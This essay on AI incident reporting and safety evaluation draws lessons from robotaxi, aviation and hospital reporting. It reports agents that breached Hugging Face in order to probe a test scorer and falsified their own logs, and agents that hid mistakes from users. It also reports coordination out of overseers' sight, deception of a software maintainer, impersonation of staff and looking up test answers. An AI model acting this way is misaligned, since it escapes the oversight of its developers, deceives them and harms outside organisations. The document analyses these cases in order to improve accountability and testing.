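On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. The announcement followed a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. It then promised criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach.

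Under OpenAI's new scheme, employees can flag a possible case, and safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to publish, according to a Reuters article in The Standard. OpenAI wants to publish quickly, even before it fully understands the behaviour. It put the Hugging Face case in a separate category for complex investigations that involve third parties.

The first six reports include cases in which models hid mistakes from users, uploaded files to the internet so that they could cite them, and used websites to pass information to each other. OpenAI could publish these cases even if nobody had been hurt, so outside researchers can read about behaviour that SB 53 would probably never have revealed.

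OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual cases and aren't evidence of how often such behaviour happens. They are an initial, incomplete set of known cases and don't reflect the full range or severity of what the scheme covers. Readers therefore can't use them to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's, or one year with the next. OpenAI could make the reports more useful by publishing how many cases employees flagged, how many it investigated and how many agent tasks it ran over the same period.

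The bigger weakness is that OpenAI decides what to publish about itself. It has acknowledged some incidents only after others reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages. Clear criteria make it harder to keep a case quiet without explanation, but outsiders can't check how the company applied them to a case they don't know about.

AI companies also share information with one another under an agreement within the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The agreement covers weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety or security, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of the agreement's use unclear. A model that sends a false tip to the police doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories,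 because the model hasn't been attacked and the ability to write a plausible paragraph is unlikely to count as a dangerous capability.

In its slides at a NIST workshop in May 2026, the forum distinguished this continuous sharing from incident reporting, which it defined as a formal notice to a government body (NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026)). Both are useful, but only incident reporting gives the facts to someone outside the industry.

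### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its brief on 18 September, before Anthropic disclosed the police and visa cases. Its proposals nevertheless fit them well:

| Recommendation | Why the 2026 cases support it |
| --- | --- |
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | The false tip went to spam, and no law clearly required a report |
| Include incidents during training, testing and internal use | All four cases happened before or outside ordinary commercial use |
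| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | The outside investigations of the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and limited in scope |
| Make it easier to attribute an agent's actions | Hugging Face found the intruder days before OpenAI identified it |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Several notices came when ordinary logs were close to deletion |
| Pilot a safe harbour for candid, early reports | OpenAI knew about the German wiki and kept quiet |
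| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | The EU rules don't require companies to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry |

The known cases would not overwhelm the authorities, though companies may object that reports of near misses would. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and its author thinks the real total is over 80. By comparison, NASA's aviation reporting system receives more than 300 reports a day.

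There could be many more blocked attempts, however. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day, and its controls stop an uninstructed action in one in 10,000 of them. That makes 100 near misses a day, or 36,500 a year, and most of them might come from the same badly worded instruction. A regulator could ask for one full report on each new kind of event, plus monthly counts of repeats and total tasks. This would limit the paperwork and supply the denominator that OpenAI's reports lack.

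The recommendation on training and testing would have a limited effect in California. SB 53 already covers models that a company uses only internally, and a report must state whether the incident involved internal use. The Hugging Face breach was not reportable because the harm was less severe than the law requires. Removing the exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception would change little unless the state also lowered that threshold.

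Better attribution could shorten the time to detection more than any other change. If each agent's requests to a website had carried an identifier for the company running it, the police could have traced the tip to Anthropic in July, provided someone had checked the spam folder. Anthropic would also have needed an address for complaints and someone to read them. An identifier works only if the agent sends it, so it would help more with an agent on a badly designed task than with one hiding its activity.

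### Outsiders and users of open models

The Mitiga executive's main complaint is that the October practices are written from the laboratory's point of view. By his account, about half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party, and none of the organisations hit was training or testing an agent at the time. They therefore fall outside the document's main audience. His company sells security services, so he has a reason to stress what customers should do for themselves, but he is right that the laboratory knows what its agent sent and only the organisation that received it knows what happened when it arrived. He wants the firms that use agents to publish their own near misses too.

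Outsiders have some ways to report. SB 53 requires California to let members of the public report critical safety incidents. Companies that signed the EU code have agreed to tell users and other third parties about any direct reporting channels. The October practices recommend that companies set up a way to receive reports from outside. But California's channel has the same high threshold as the duty on developers, and a company's own reporting channel is useful only to someone who already knows which company to contact. A webmaster who finds a strange submission in a spam folder doesn't know that, and the submission doesn't meet California's threshold.

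Participants in NIST's May workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A bank that buys an agent could use such a term to require notice of an incident within a day. The Philadelphia police had no contract with Anthropic, so their protection would have to come from a law like the one Australia is planning.

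Open models create a different gap. A company that runs a model on its own servers can search its logs for an incident, as Anthropic did, but if it releases the model's weights, anyone can run a copy on their own computer, and the company normally can't see what the copy does. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York's RAISE Act can't deal with this because it covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them. A smaller open model with permission to browse the web and make payments may be riskier than a larger one that only answers questions. Matias and Zhang propose criteria based on an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it.

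Suppose the firm had built its payment agent from an open model and another company's agent software, and had run both on its own server. The clerk reports the false account number to her manager. The model's maker has no log of the event, and the software company may have none either. If the model is below the size threshold, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a report, however many firms have the same problem. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone involved in supplying and running an agent, which here would include the clerk's employer.

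Extending the duty to every such employer would be hard to enforce, and a small firm might not know it had the duty. Matias and Zhang also suggest infrastructure that makes reporting easier, which seems the better place to start. For example, a public body could accept a short report from anyone, without asking which model was involved. For the false tip, the police could have supplied the time, 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, and the text of the message. The body could then have asked each large AI company to search its logs for a match. If the tip had come from an open model on someone's own computer, the searches would have found nothing, and investigators would have had to rely on the website's own records.

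## From a report to a safety test

When a fire crew reports that a robotaxi drove over one of the crew's hoses, the robotaxi's company can fix its own software, but other companies' cars may have the same fault. Safety evaluators turn such reports into tests so they can check every company's cars for the fault, and check again after each update.

### One fire scene, step by step

Suppose that at night a robotaxi turns into a street where firefighters are working. A fire engine with flashing lights blocks one lane, smoke drifts across the road, and a hose full of water lies across the other lane. A firefighter waves the car back. The car slows, then drives over the hose.

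The evaluator first reconstructs the scene from the car's recording and the crew's account. The recording gives precise positions, but only of what the sensors detected, so the crew has to say where the hose ran behind the smoke. When the evaluator replays the recording to test new software, the people in it don't react to what the car now does. If the car stops ten metres earlier, the recorded firefighter still jumps out of the way. The evaluator therefore needs a simulation in which people react to the car, and should ask firefighters how they would react.

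The evaluator then changes one thing at a time to find out what mattered:

| Simulated scene | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Everything as it happened | Drives over the hose |
| No smoke | Stops |
| No flashing lights | Stops |
| No firefighter | Drives over the hose |
| A different model of fire engine | Drives over the hose |

The smoke and the lights together caused the failure, perhaps because the lit smoke hid the hose. Neither the model of fire engine nor the firefighter affected the result. The evaluator should still keep the firefighter in the test, because a car that ignores a firefighter's signal has a second fault.

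Next come the variations. The evaluator might use three kinds of lights (off, flashing, flashing with flares on the road), three amounts of smoke, three states of the hose (absent, flat, full) and four hand signals (none, stop, go back, drive through). That makes

3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 108

scenes, or 216 with each one by day and by night. A simulator can run them all, but a test track with real smoke and real hoses might manage a dozen. Twelve well-chosen scenes are enough to include every pair of conditions, such as thick smoke with a flat hose. But this failure needed lights, smoke and a hose at once, and 12 scenes leave out most combinations of three. The track is more useful for checking that simulated smoke affects the sensors as real smoke does.

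*V&V takes on pacing the frontier*, a post by an engineer who works on testing driverless vehicles, calls such a grid a coverage map and each combination a bucket. It argues that when a new failure is found, the evaluator should add a dimension to the map, not just another scene. If nobody had thought of hand signals before the fire crew's report, the evaluator should now vary them in the tests for roadworks and school crossings too.

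The pass mark has to be something an observer can measure. A car might pass if it stops at least five metres before the hose and follows the firefighter's signal within ten seconds. Some of the scenes should contain nothing to avoid, such as a fire engine parked outside its own station. Otherwise, a car that stops whenever it sees a fire engine would do well in the test, even though it would block streets unnecessarily in normal use.

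The evaluator should also keep some of the 216 scenes secret, preferably all 54 in which the firefighter waves the car through. If the software does well on the published scenes and badly on those, it has probably learned the test rather than how to behave at a fire. Choosing 54 scenes at random wouldn't achieve much, because a company that trained its software on the other 162 would have seen scenes almost identical to the secret ones.

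The last step is to check whether scores predict what happens on the street. Suppose one software release scores 80% and the next scores 95%. Cars running each release encounter 2,000 real emergency scenes, and they obstruct crews 16 times with the old release and six times with the new one. If the releases were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would happen only about 3% of the time, so the scores do seem to predict obstructions. If the cars had obstructed crews equally often with both releases, the evaluator would have to rethink the test. The car's log may record an obstruction as a correct stop, so the evaluator needs the fire crews' reports for this check as well as for building the test.

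### Libraries of driving scenes

Evaluators can build on decades of research reconstructing crashes. Since 1999, the German In-Depth Accident Study has sent teams to about 2,000 injury crashes a year around Hanover and Dresden. The teams measure the scene and work out how each vehicle moved. Engineers can then run the crash in a simulator with different driving software.

In 2018 Till Menzel, Gerrit Bagschik and Markus Maurer, of the Technical University of Braunschweig, distinguished three ways of describing a scene. A functional scenario describes it in words, such as "a car meets a hose in smoke". A logical scenario gives ranges, such as visibility of 5 to 50 metres. A concrete scenario gives exact values that a simulator can run. Scenario databases such as Safety Pool, which the University of Warwick helps to run, label scenes by road, weather and other traffic, so an evaluator can pick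 out the scenes a car is likely to meet in a particular city.

Companies also keep their own collections of scenes. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, describes in *Stories from the road* how it uses unfamiliar encounters on Texas freight routes to improve its software. A company has little reason to share such scenes with competitors, since they cost money to collect and may show where its software performed badly. The public databases therefore lean towards crashes and may never include a car that blocks a fire engine without touching it.

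In 2021 Waymo published simulations of 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Its software avoided most of them, but an attentive human driver might have avoided many of them too. In 2022 Waymo's researchers therefore extended the method by adding a model of a driver who is never drunk or tired and never looks away from the danger. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes used for this comparison, and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

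This imaginary driver is a much better benchmark than the average human. Waymo now also applies it to scenes from its own test driving and from experts, but Waymo wrote the model, built the simulator and scored the results. The comparison also covers only collisions, so a car that stopped on top of a fire hose could pass.

In February 2026 Waymo described a newer simulator, built on a Google DeepMind model, that can generate camera and laser data for scenes its cars have never encountered, such as a tornado. It could presumably simulate a smoke-filled street too, but someone would still have to request that scene and check the simulated smoke against real smoke.

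### The American driving standard

On 30 July 2026 NHTSA announced a partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of the engineering body SAE International, to develop the first national performance standards for automated driving. The work includes gathering data, and Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) puts the federal contribution at $5 million over three years. That is about $1.7 million a year, a little over half of what NASA expects to spend on processing aviation reports.

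The announced plan leaves open whether the data will include reports from the field. NHTSA already has the companies' crash reports, so those would be the easiest to use. But they contain few of the encounters with emergency crews that led the agency to write to the industry earlier that month. To write a good test for a fire scene, the partnership would have to get information from fire departments or use California's records of immobilised cars and police notices.

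The law also limits what kind of test NHTSA can adopt. Congress requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1972 that a test must give the same result when repeated under the same conditions. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they need to know the test beforehand, which makes secret scenes difficult. NHTSA could instead publish ranges for the test conditions and choose the exact values on the day, as its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking does with speed. A company would then know that the test would include smoke and hoses, but not how thick the smoke would be or where the hoses would lie.

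### What METR could examine at OpenAI

An AI agent's failure can be much harder to reconstruct than a car's. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders try to reconstruct the incident, which resulted in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of use of its models.

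They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. On the first visit, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the sample would have been a poor basis for judging how most agents behaved. After METR pointed this out, OpenAI supplied nearly all the transcripts of agents that had used the main message board.

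METR concluded that about 1,200 agents were communicating even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents' instructions had made clear which approach they could use, and many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some looked for ways to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages. Investigators who rely on an agent's log therefore have to check that it is accurate.

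The test contributed to the problem. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into by the permitted route. OpenAI's agents weren't told this, and those with impossible tasks had a strong reason to look for a way to cheat. This finding came from a question that OpenAI asked METR to add.

METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, and much of what a designer would need for a lasting fix lay outside them:

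- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether it was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were adequate

The agreement excluded the message boards that the agents had been improvising since May, and their move further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also couldn't put new questions to the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They could describe what it did, but couldn't vary the conditions the way an evaluator would with the fire scene.

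Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the reading agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. It noticed no deliberate deception by them but doubted that it would have spotted any.

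OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise in the report, the redactions took out nothing important to its conclusions. It also admitted that it had tried not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting decisions. A reader commenting on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called for access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, by law if necessary. That is the right model for serious cases, since the board can demand evidence and publishes its own findings, but its investigations take a year or more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted a quick account of the basic facts and then a search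 for root causes lasting weeks or months.

METR's findings suggest a test in which an evaluator gives many agents an impossible task at the same time, on a network sealed off from the outside world, and checks whether they report that it can't be done. Similarly, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company often turns one of its own known failures into a fixed set of tasks, and its tests for GPT-6.2 cover unauthorised coordination between agents.

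OpenAI has also compared such scores with behaviour in real use. In one study, models that thought a lot about what the test required respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although models often notice that they are being tested and might be expected to behave better then. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in use. Such a score can therefore help to show which of two models is safer, but it shouldn't be read as the rate at which either will misbehave.

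### Flaw reports from outsiders

Most people who find a fault in an AI model don't work for its maker or for an evaluator. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for them. They borrowed the idea from computer security, where companies have long invited outsiders to report weaknesses. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules about what they may do while testing. AI companies would run programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and would promise not to sue or ban researchers who followed the rules. A shared centre would pass each report to everyone it concerned.

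The centre matters because the same flaw often affects several companies' models. A researcher who finds a phrase that gets round one model's safeguards can tell its maker, but may not know that four others have the same weakness. An evaluator could also build tests from the centre's reports. The proposal suits researchers who look for flaws better than it suits bystanders, who may not know that an AI system was involved and won't fill in a technical form.

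Engineers at Parse, a small Californian company, suspected that OpenAI's agents had used their service, so they searched public web data for traces. The agents hadn't used it, but the engineers found nearly a million links that the agents had created during the Hugging Face attack. DT Next's *How OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had not yet had a chance to review their report, and that checking all the cases and notifying those affected would take months. A centre like the one Longpre and colleagues want could have started passing the links to the affected websites immediately.

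### The promise of embedded evaluators

Outsiders could learn more if they worked inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. A month later, *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold* (Linford, 2026) cited a Reuters report that both companies had sought control over what their evaluators publish.

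On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
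| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run, where METR had proposed a broad survey |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

These are useful projects by capable organisations. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, and OpenAI can't ask it to remove findings just because they are unfavourable. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's tests are any good, which was also the evaluator's last step in the fire scene.

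But the evaluators have less access than Altman promised. They can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under a voluntary White House accord, and three of its former safety researchers see them as a retreat from the September pledge. An evaluator with an employee's access might have learned that OpenAI officials had decided not to disclose the German wiki case. An evaluator with an agreed list of questions would probably have had to know to ask about it.

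### When the evaluator causes the incident

Evaluators of AI agents often run the agents themselves, which makes them operators too. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions. In the worst, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

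Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which made 43 of the 122 attempts, so about one in five of its runs went wrong. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* rightly warns against reading AISI's numbers as a failure rate for commercial products. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to test the models at their most capable. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent think it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. METR had found the same kind of pressure at OpenAI.

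The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. AISI stopped every run within an hour. It had no monitoring designed for the exercise itself, and it admitted it had been slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. It has promised tighter network controls, live monitoring, and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It also planned to have METR review the incident.

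Three months later, something similar happened to Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the FrontierMath mathematics test. Trajectory Labs, a small evaluation company, wanted to see how agents would handle an impossible task. It told them to find the official answers to FrontierMath problems that didn't exist, and never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents started probing Epoch's real website, and some posed as its staff. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Epoch noticed the activity, while Trajectory found it by rereading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

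The two organisations agreed to continue with a copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents reached the real one again. From 26 October Epoch took part in further tests knowing that the agents would have internet access. Trajectory suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that the agents got no private data. Trajectory identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently verified this.

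Both organisations published accounts. Trajectory admitted that it had begun without Epoch's permission. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), it also admitted that oversight had lapsed while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

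Each standard would have helped in at least one of these cases, but evaluators can seek consent only from outsiders they can identify in advance. Trajectory could have asked Epoch, because it knew its agents would look for answers on Epoch's website, but AISI couldn't have asked every software maintainer an agent might approach. In such cases the evaluator has to keep the agents away from outsiders, and Trajectory now recommends strictly isolated tests even when the subject isn't cybersecurity. Evaluators also need to check that the isolation works. Irregular, a company that builds tests for AI laboratories, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it gave a simulated target a made-up company name that happened to match a real website. The test had internet access, and in a handful of runs the models targeted the real site.

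Full reporting should include a count. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) points out that Irregular's account doesn't say how many times its tests led to attacks on real systems, whereas AISI gave both the failures and the number of runs. Neely thinks Trajectory and Epoch stayed honest because each was certain the other would publish. That is plausible for two organisations that had both seen the evidence, but the same pressure wouldn't have worked with the Philadelphia police, who didn't know that an AI model had written to them.

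### Tests that leak and tests that look backwards

Once a test is public, companies can train on it, deliberately or by accident, which raises scores without making the system safer. Volkswagen went further and cheated, designing its diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and run cleanly only during it. Regulators found out after researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI agent with internet access may also look up the answers during the test. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration, and Evidence* (2026) describes how Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did this because the test's list of permitted websites was too broad.

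Secret questions help, but there are usually too few of them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI paid for 300 FrontierMath problems and has the questions and solutions to all but 50. If a model gets 80% of those 50 right, chance alone could move that score by about 11 points either way, so a modest advantage on the problems OpenAI has seen would be hard to detect. Secret questions also become less useful over time, because a company that keeps only the versions that score well on them is slowly fitting its model to them. Evaluators have to keep writing new questions, and fresh incident reports are a good source.

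Tests based on past incidents have a different weakness, which is that they can't include what hasn't happened yet. There is a way to estimate how much is missing, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next report describes something new is roughly the number of kinds of event that have occurred exactly once, divided by the total number of reports. Suppose a city has 60 reports of robotaxis at emergency scenes. They fall into 20 kinds, and nine of those kinds have occurred only once:

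9 ÷ 60 = 15%

About one report in seven would then describe something that no test based on the existing reports covers. The estimate assumes that the cars and the streets stay the same, so a major update makes it unreliable.

Short tests can also miss some kinds of failure. Kasneci and Kasneci cite research in which AI systems behaved safely in single exchanges but not over long conversations, as risk built up. Similarly, an evaluator who tested OpenAI's agents one at a time would not have seen about 700 of them join the same attack. OpenAI now also uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour that its fixed tests don't cover. These agents may find failures before anyone outside the company does, provided the evaluator keeps them off other people's websites.

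## Why reports are not made, shared or acted on

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's driverless-car unit, emailed seven executives and lawyers to warn that the company's test driving was unsafe. Five days later one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Information later published the email.

Miller, an Uber manager, wrote that Uber had damaged a car nearly every other day in February and was hitting something every 15,000 miles. The Verge's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving program just days before fatal collision* (2018) adds that near misses happened as often as every 100 miles. Fourteen damaged cars in the month, at one per 15,000 miles, would mean about 7,500 miles of driving and up to 75 near misses a day. Uber took two weeks to properly investigate one near collision, and nobody followed up on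 a car that had driven onto the pavement until Miller raised it.

He thought Uber could cut the fleet by up to 85% without slowing development, because it was already collecting more than enough data. On these figures, a cut of that size would have left about 11 near misses a day to review. He also asked for a second backup driver in each car, which Uber had stopped providing the previous October. According to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*, he wanted tests to stop after every accident.

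The only direct reply Miller got was from his manager, who assured him that someone would look into the problems. In the five days before the crash, Uber could have put a second person back in each car, or parked the cars until it could, though that was little time to reorganise a test programme. The driver in Tempe was alone, and records indicate that her phone was streaming a television show. After the crash, Uber took up Miller's concerns in its safety review and resumed testing with two people in each car.

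Harris's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that federal investigators learned of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode over about 18 months. Miller's figures imply that 14 cars were damaged in one month. He may have included very minor damage or cars under manual control, but investigators may also not have heard about every incident.

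### What Macrae found at Uber

*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) analyses 48 public documents about the Uber crash and sorts its causes into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or failed to find out) and cultural. Several of these explain why Uber learned so little from what its staff saw.

One reason reports are not acted on is "learning lag", in which a company generates surprises faster than it can study them. Another is "insensitivity to experience". Uber's backup drivers regularly met pedestrians crossing away from marked crossings and were trained to watch for them, but Uber had no strong process for getting what the drivers knew to the developers. The software wasn't designed to expect such pedestrians. It detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit and killed her, then switched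 between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time it switched, it could no longer use the record of her earlier movement to predict her path.

Macrae also describes how Uber's leaders focused on the number of miles its cars drove by themselves. Uber measured its progress by that number, and Miller's proposal was hard to accept because it would have reduced it.

Macrae's account of Uber's culture relies heavily on press interviews with current and former staff, and one crash can't show how common these problems are. His findings about the software and the drivers are better supported, because they come mainly from the federal investigation.

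### Fear of blame

Backup drivers had more to lose by raising concerns than Miller did. Macrae cites reports that some staff were afraid to do so. Before the crash, Uber had no reporting channel in which it promised not to punish staff for what they reported, and drivers had no authority to halt the tests.

The aftermath would not have reassured them. The NTSB found that the driver's distraction was the probable cause and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

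The usual remedy is a just culture, in which employers punish recklessness but not honest mistakes. The Tempe case shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. Watching television while supervising a test car looks reckless, but Uber had also left one person to watch a mostly uneventful road for hours, and it only occasionally reviewed its in-car camera footage. A driver whose attention had merely wandered couldn't be sure how her manager would judge it.

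Employers also object that a promise of leniency protects bad workers. Wei and Heim describe NASA's confidential reporting scheme for US railways, which only 23 of about 800 companies had joined by 2022. Some later left because they thought it didn't work. After a derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, the largest freight railways promised to join, but talks stalled over when they could still discipline a worker who had reported a violation. Two of them later began limited trials. An employer can reasonably want to discipline a worker who reports taking the same dangerous shortcut every month, but it could use evidence from other sources instead of the reports, as the FAA can with pilots.

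### Candid reports as evidence in court

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, says companies don't share frank accounts of how their AI systems hurt people mainly because the injured could use those accounts as evidence in lawsuits. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. To show the legal risk, McGregor cites a jury's decision in March 2026 that Meta and Google were liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting. He founded the AI Incident Database in the hope that companies and governments would contribute to a common record, but eight years later few do.

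Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. They also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from discovery. Physicians may not act as they said they would, but the figure suggests that fear of lawsuits is widespread among them.

McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase liability. In the invented payment case, engineers might receive the rule "never change an account number because of an email" without learning what happened. They could follow the rule without realizing that the agent treats text in emails as instructions and might follow a different one later. Involving lawyers doesn't guarantee secrecy. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One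 to hand over a report its lawyers had arranged on its data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar one anyway.

### The safe-harbour dispute

Some people want the law to protect companies that report promptly and honestly, because they think punishing companies for honest reports mostly leads them to write less down. They also argue that only the designer knows why its system failed, and that one honest account could prevent the same harm at many other companies.

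Under SAFE, a recent proposal backed by more than 120 organisations, companies would immediately notify the organisation affected by an AI agent's incident and would notify exposed customers within 72 hours. They would file a confidential report within four business days and publish preliminary findings within 30 days. Regulators and affected parties would keep their legal rights. TinyFish, a company that builds AI agents, objects that a plaintiff's lawyer can demand the records a company preserves to help others learn. It notes that SAFE has neither immunity nor an independent body to hold the data, both of which NASA's system offers pilots.

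Critics reply that the FAA's promise to pilots is a poor model for protecting companies. The promise protects one person, who usually didn't design the aircraft and who shares the passengers' risk of dying in a crash. It doesn't stop passengers from suing the airline or the manufacturer. A company chose to release its product and earned money from it, and the prospect of paying for harm is one of its main reasons to be careful. Protecting the company from lawsuits would weaken that incentive, which the FAA's promise leaves in place.

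They also argue that secrecy denies redress to people who were hurt, because they must prove what went wrong using documents the company holds. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers that used confidential settlements and court orders to keep defects from the public.

The strongest evidence for the critics comes from General Motors (GM), which fitted ignition switches that could slip out of position, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. The family of Brooke Melton, who died in a GM car in 2010, sued the company. An engineer working for the family's lawyer found that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number, which had hidden the defect. The family would have had far less chance of proving this without discovery. GM began its recall in February 2014, and its compensation fund eventually linked the switch to 124 deaths.

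Both sides are partly right, because "protection" can mean different things. A law could protect employees from dismissal, companies from regulators' fines, or companies from claims by people their systems have hurt. Protecting employees seems clearly worthwhile. Waiving a fine may be reasonable in exchange for an early report, provided the report is complete, so a waiver wouldn't have covered Cruise's omission of the dragging. Limiting victims' claims needs much more justification, because the losses would fall on people the system has already hurt. GovAI's proposed safe harbour pilot would at least produce some evidence on whether companies report more when the law protects them.

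### The patient-safety law of 2005

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act is meant to protect candid analysis without hiding what happened. Hospitals can choose to send reports to a federally listed patient safety organisation, which compares events from many hospitals and advises them. The reports and analyses are confidential, and with narrow exceptions courts can't order a hospital to hand them over. The protection doesn't cover medical records or other original records that the hospital keeps for ordinary purposes.

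Suppose a hospital's triage software puts a man with a failing heart too low in the queue and he suffers lasting damage. His lawyer's position would be roughly this:

| Evidence | Can the lawyer get it? |
| --- | --- |
| The patient's medical record, including his score and waiting time | Yes |
| What the nurse remembers | Yes, by questioning her under oath |
| An incident report that state law requires | Often, though hospitals have fought this in court |
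| The nurse's account, written only for the safety organisation | Generally no |
| The organisation's comparison with similar cases elsewhere | Generally no |

The law also forbids employers from punishing staff for reporting in good faith. A criminal court can obtain protected material if a judge finds that it contains evidence of a crime and isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

The evidence on how the law has worked is mixed. In 2019 the US health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of these hospitals, 97% found the arrangement valuable, and 80% said the organisation's feedback had helped prevent future events. These are the hospitals' own opinions, and hospitals that found it useless had probably left or never joined. The national database meant to combine the organisations' data published its first results in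 2019, 14 years after Congress passed the law.

The inspector general's reviewers found that 27% of Medicare patients in hospital were harmed in October 2008, before most of the safety organisations were working, and 25% in October 2018. A comparison of two months can't isolate the effect of one law, but it gives no sign of a large improvement. Hospitals' reporting systems had captured about 14% of the harm in the 2008 sample. Hospitals had captured about half in the 2018 sample, although the later study also counted other ways of recording harm. Staff had often not regarded the missed events as harm, a problem that legal protection doesn't address.

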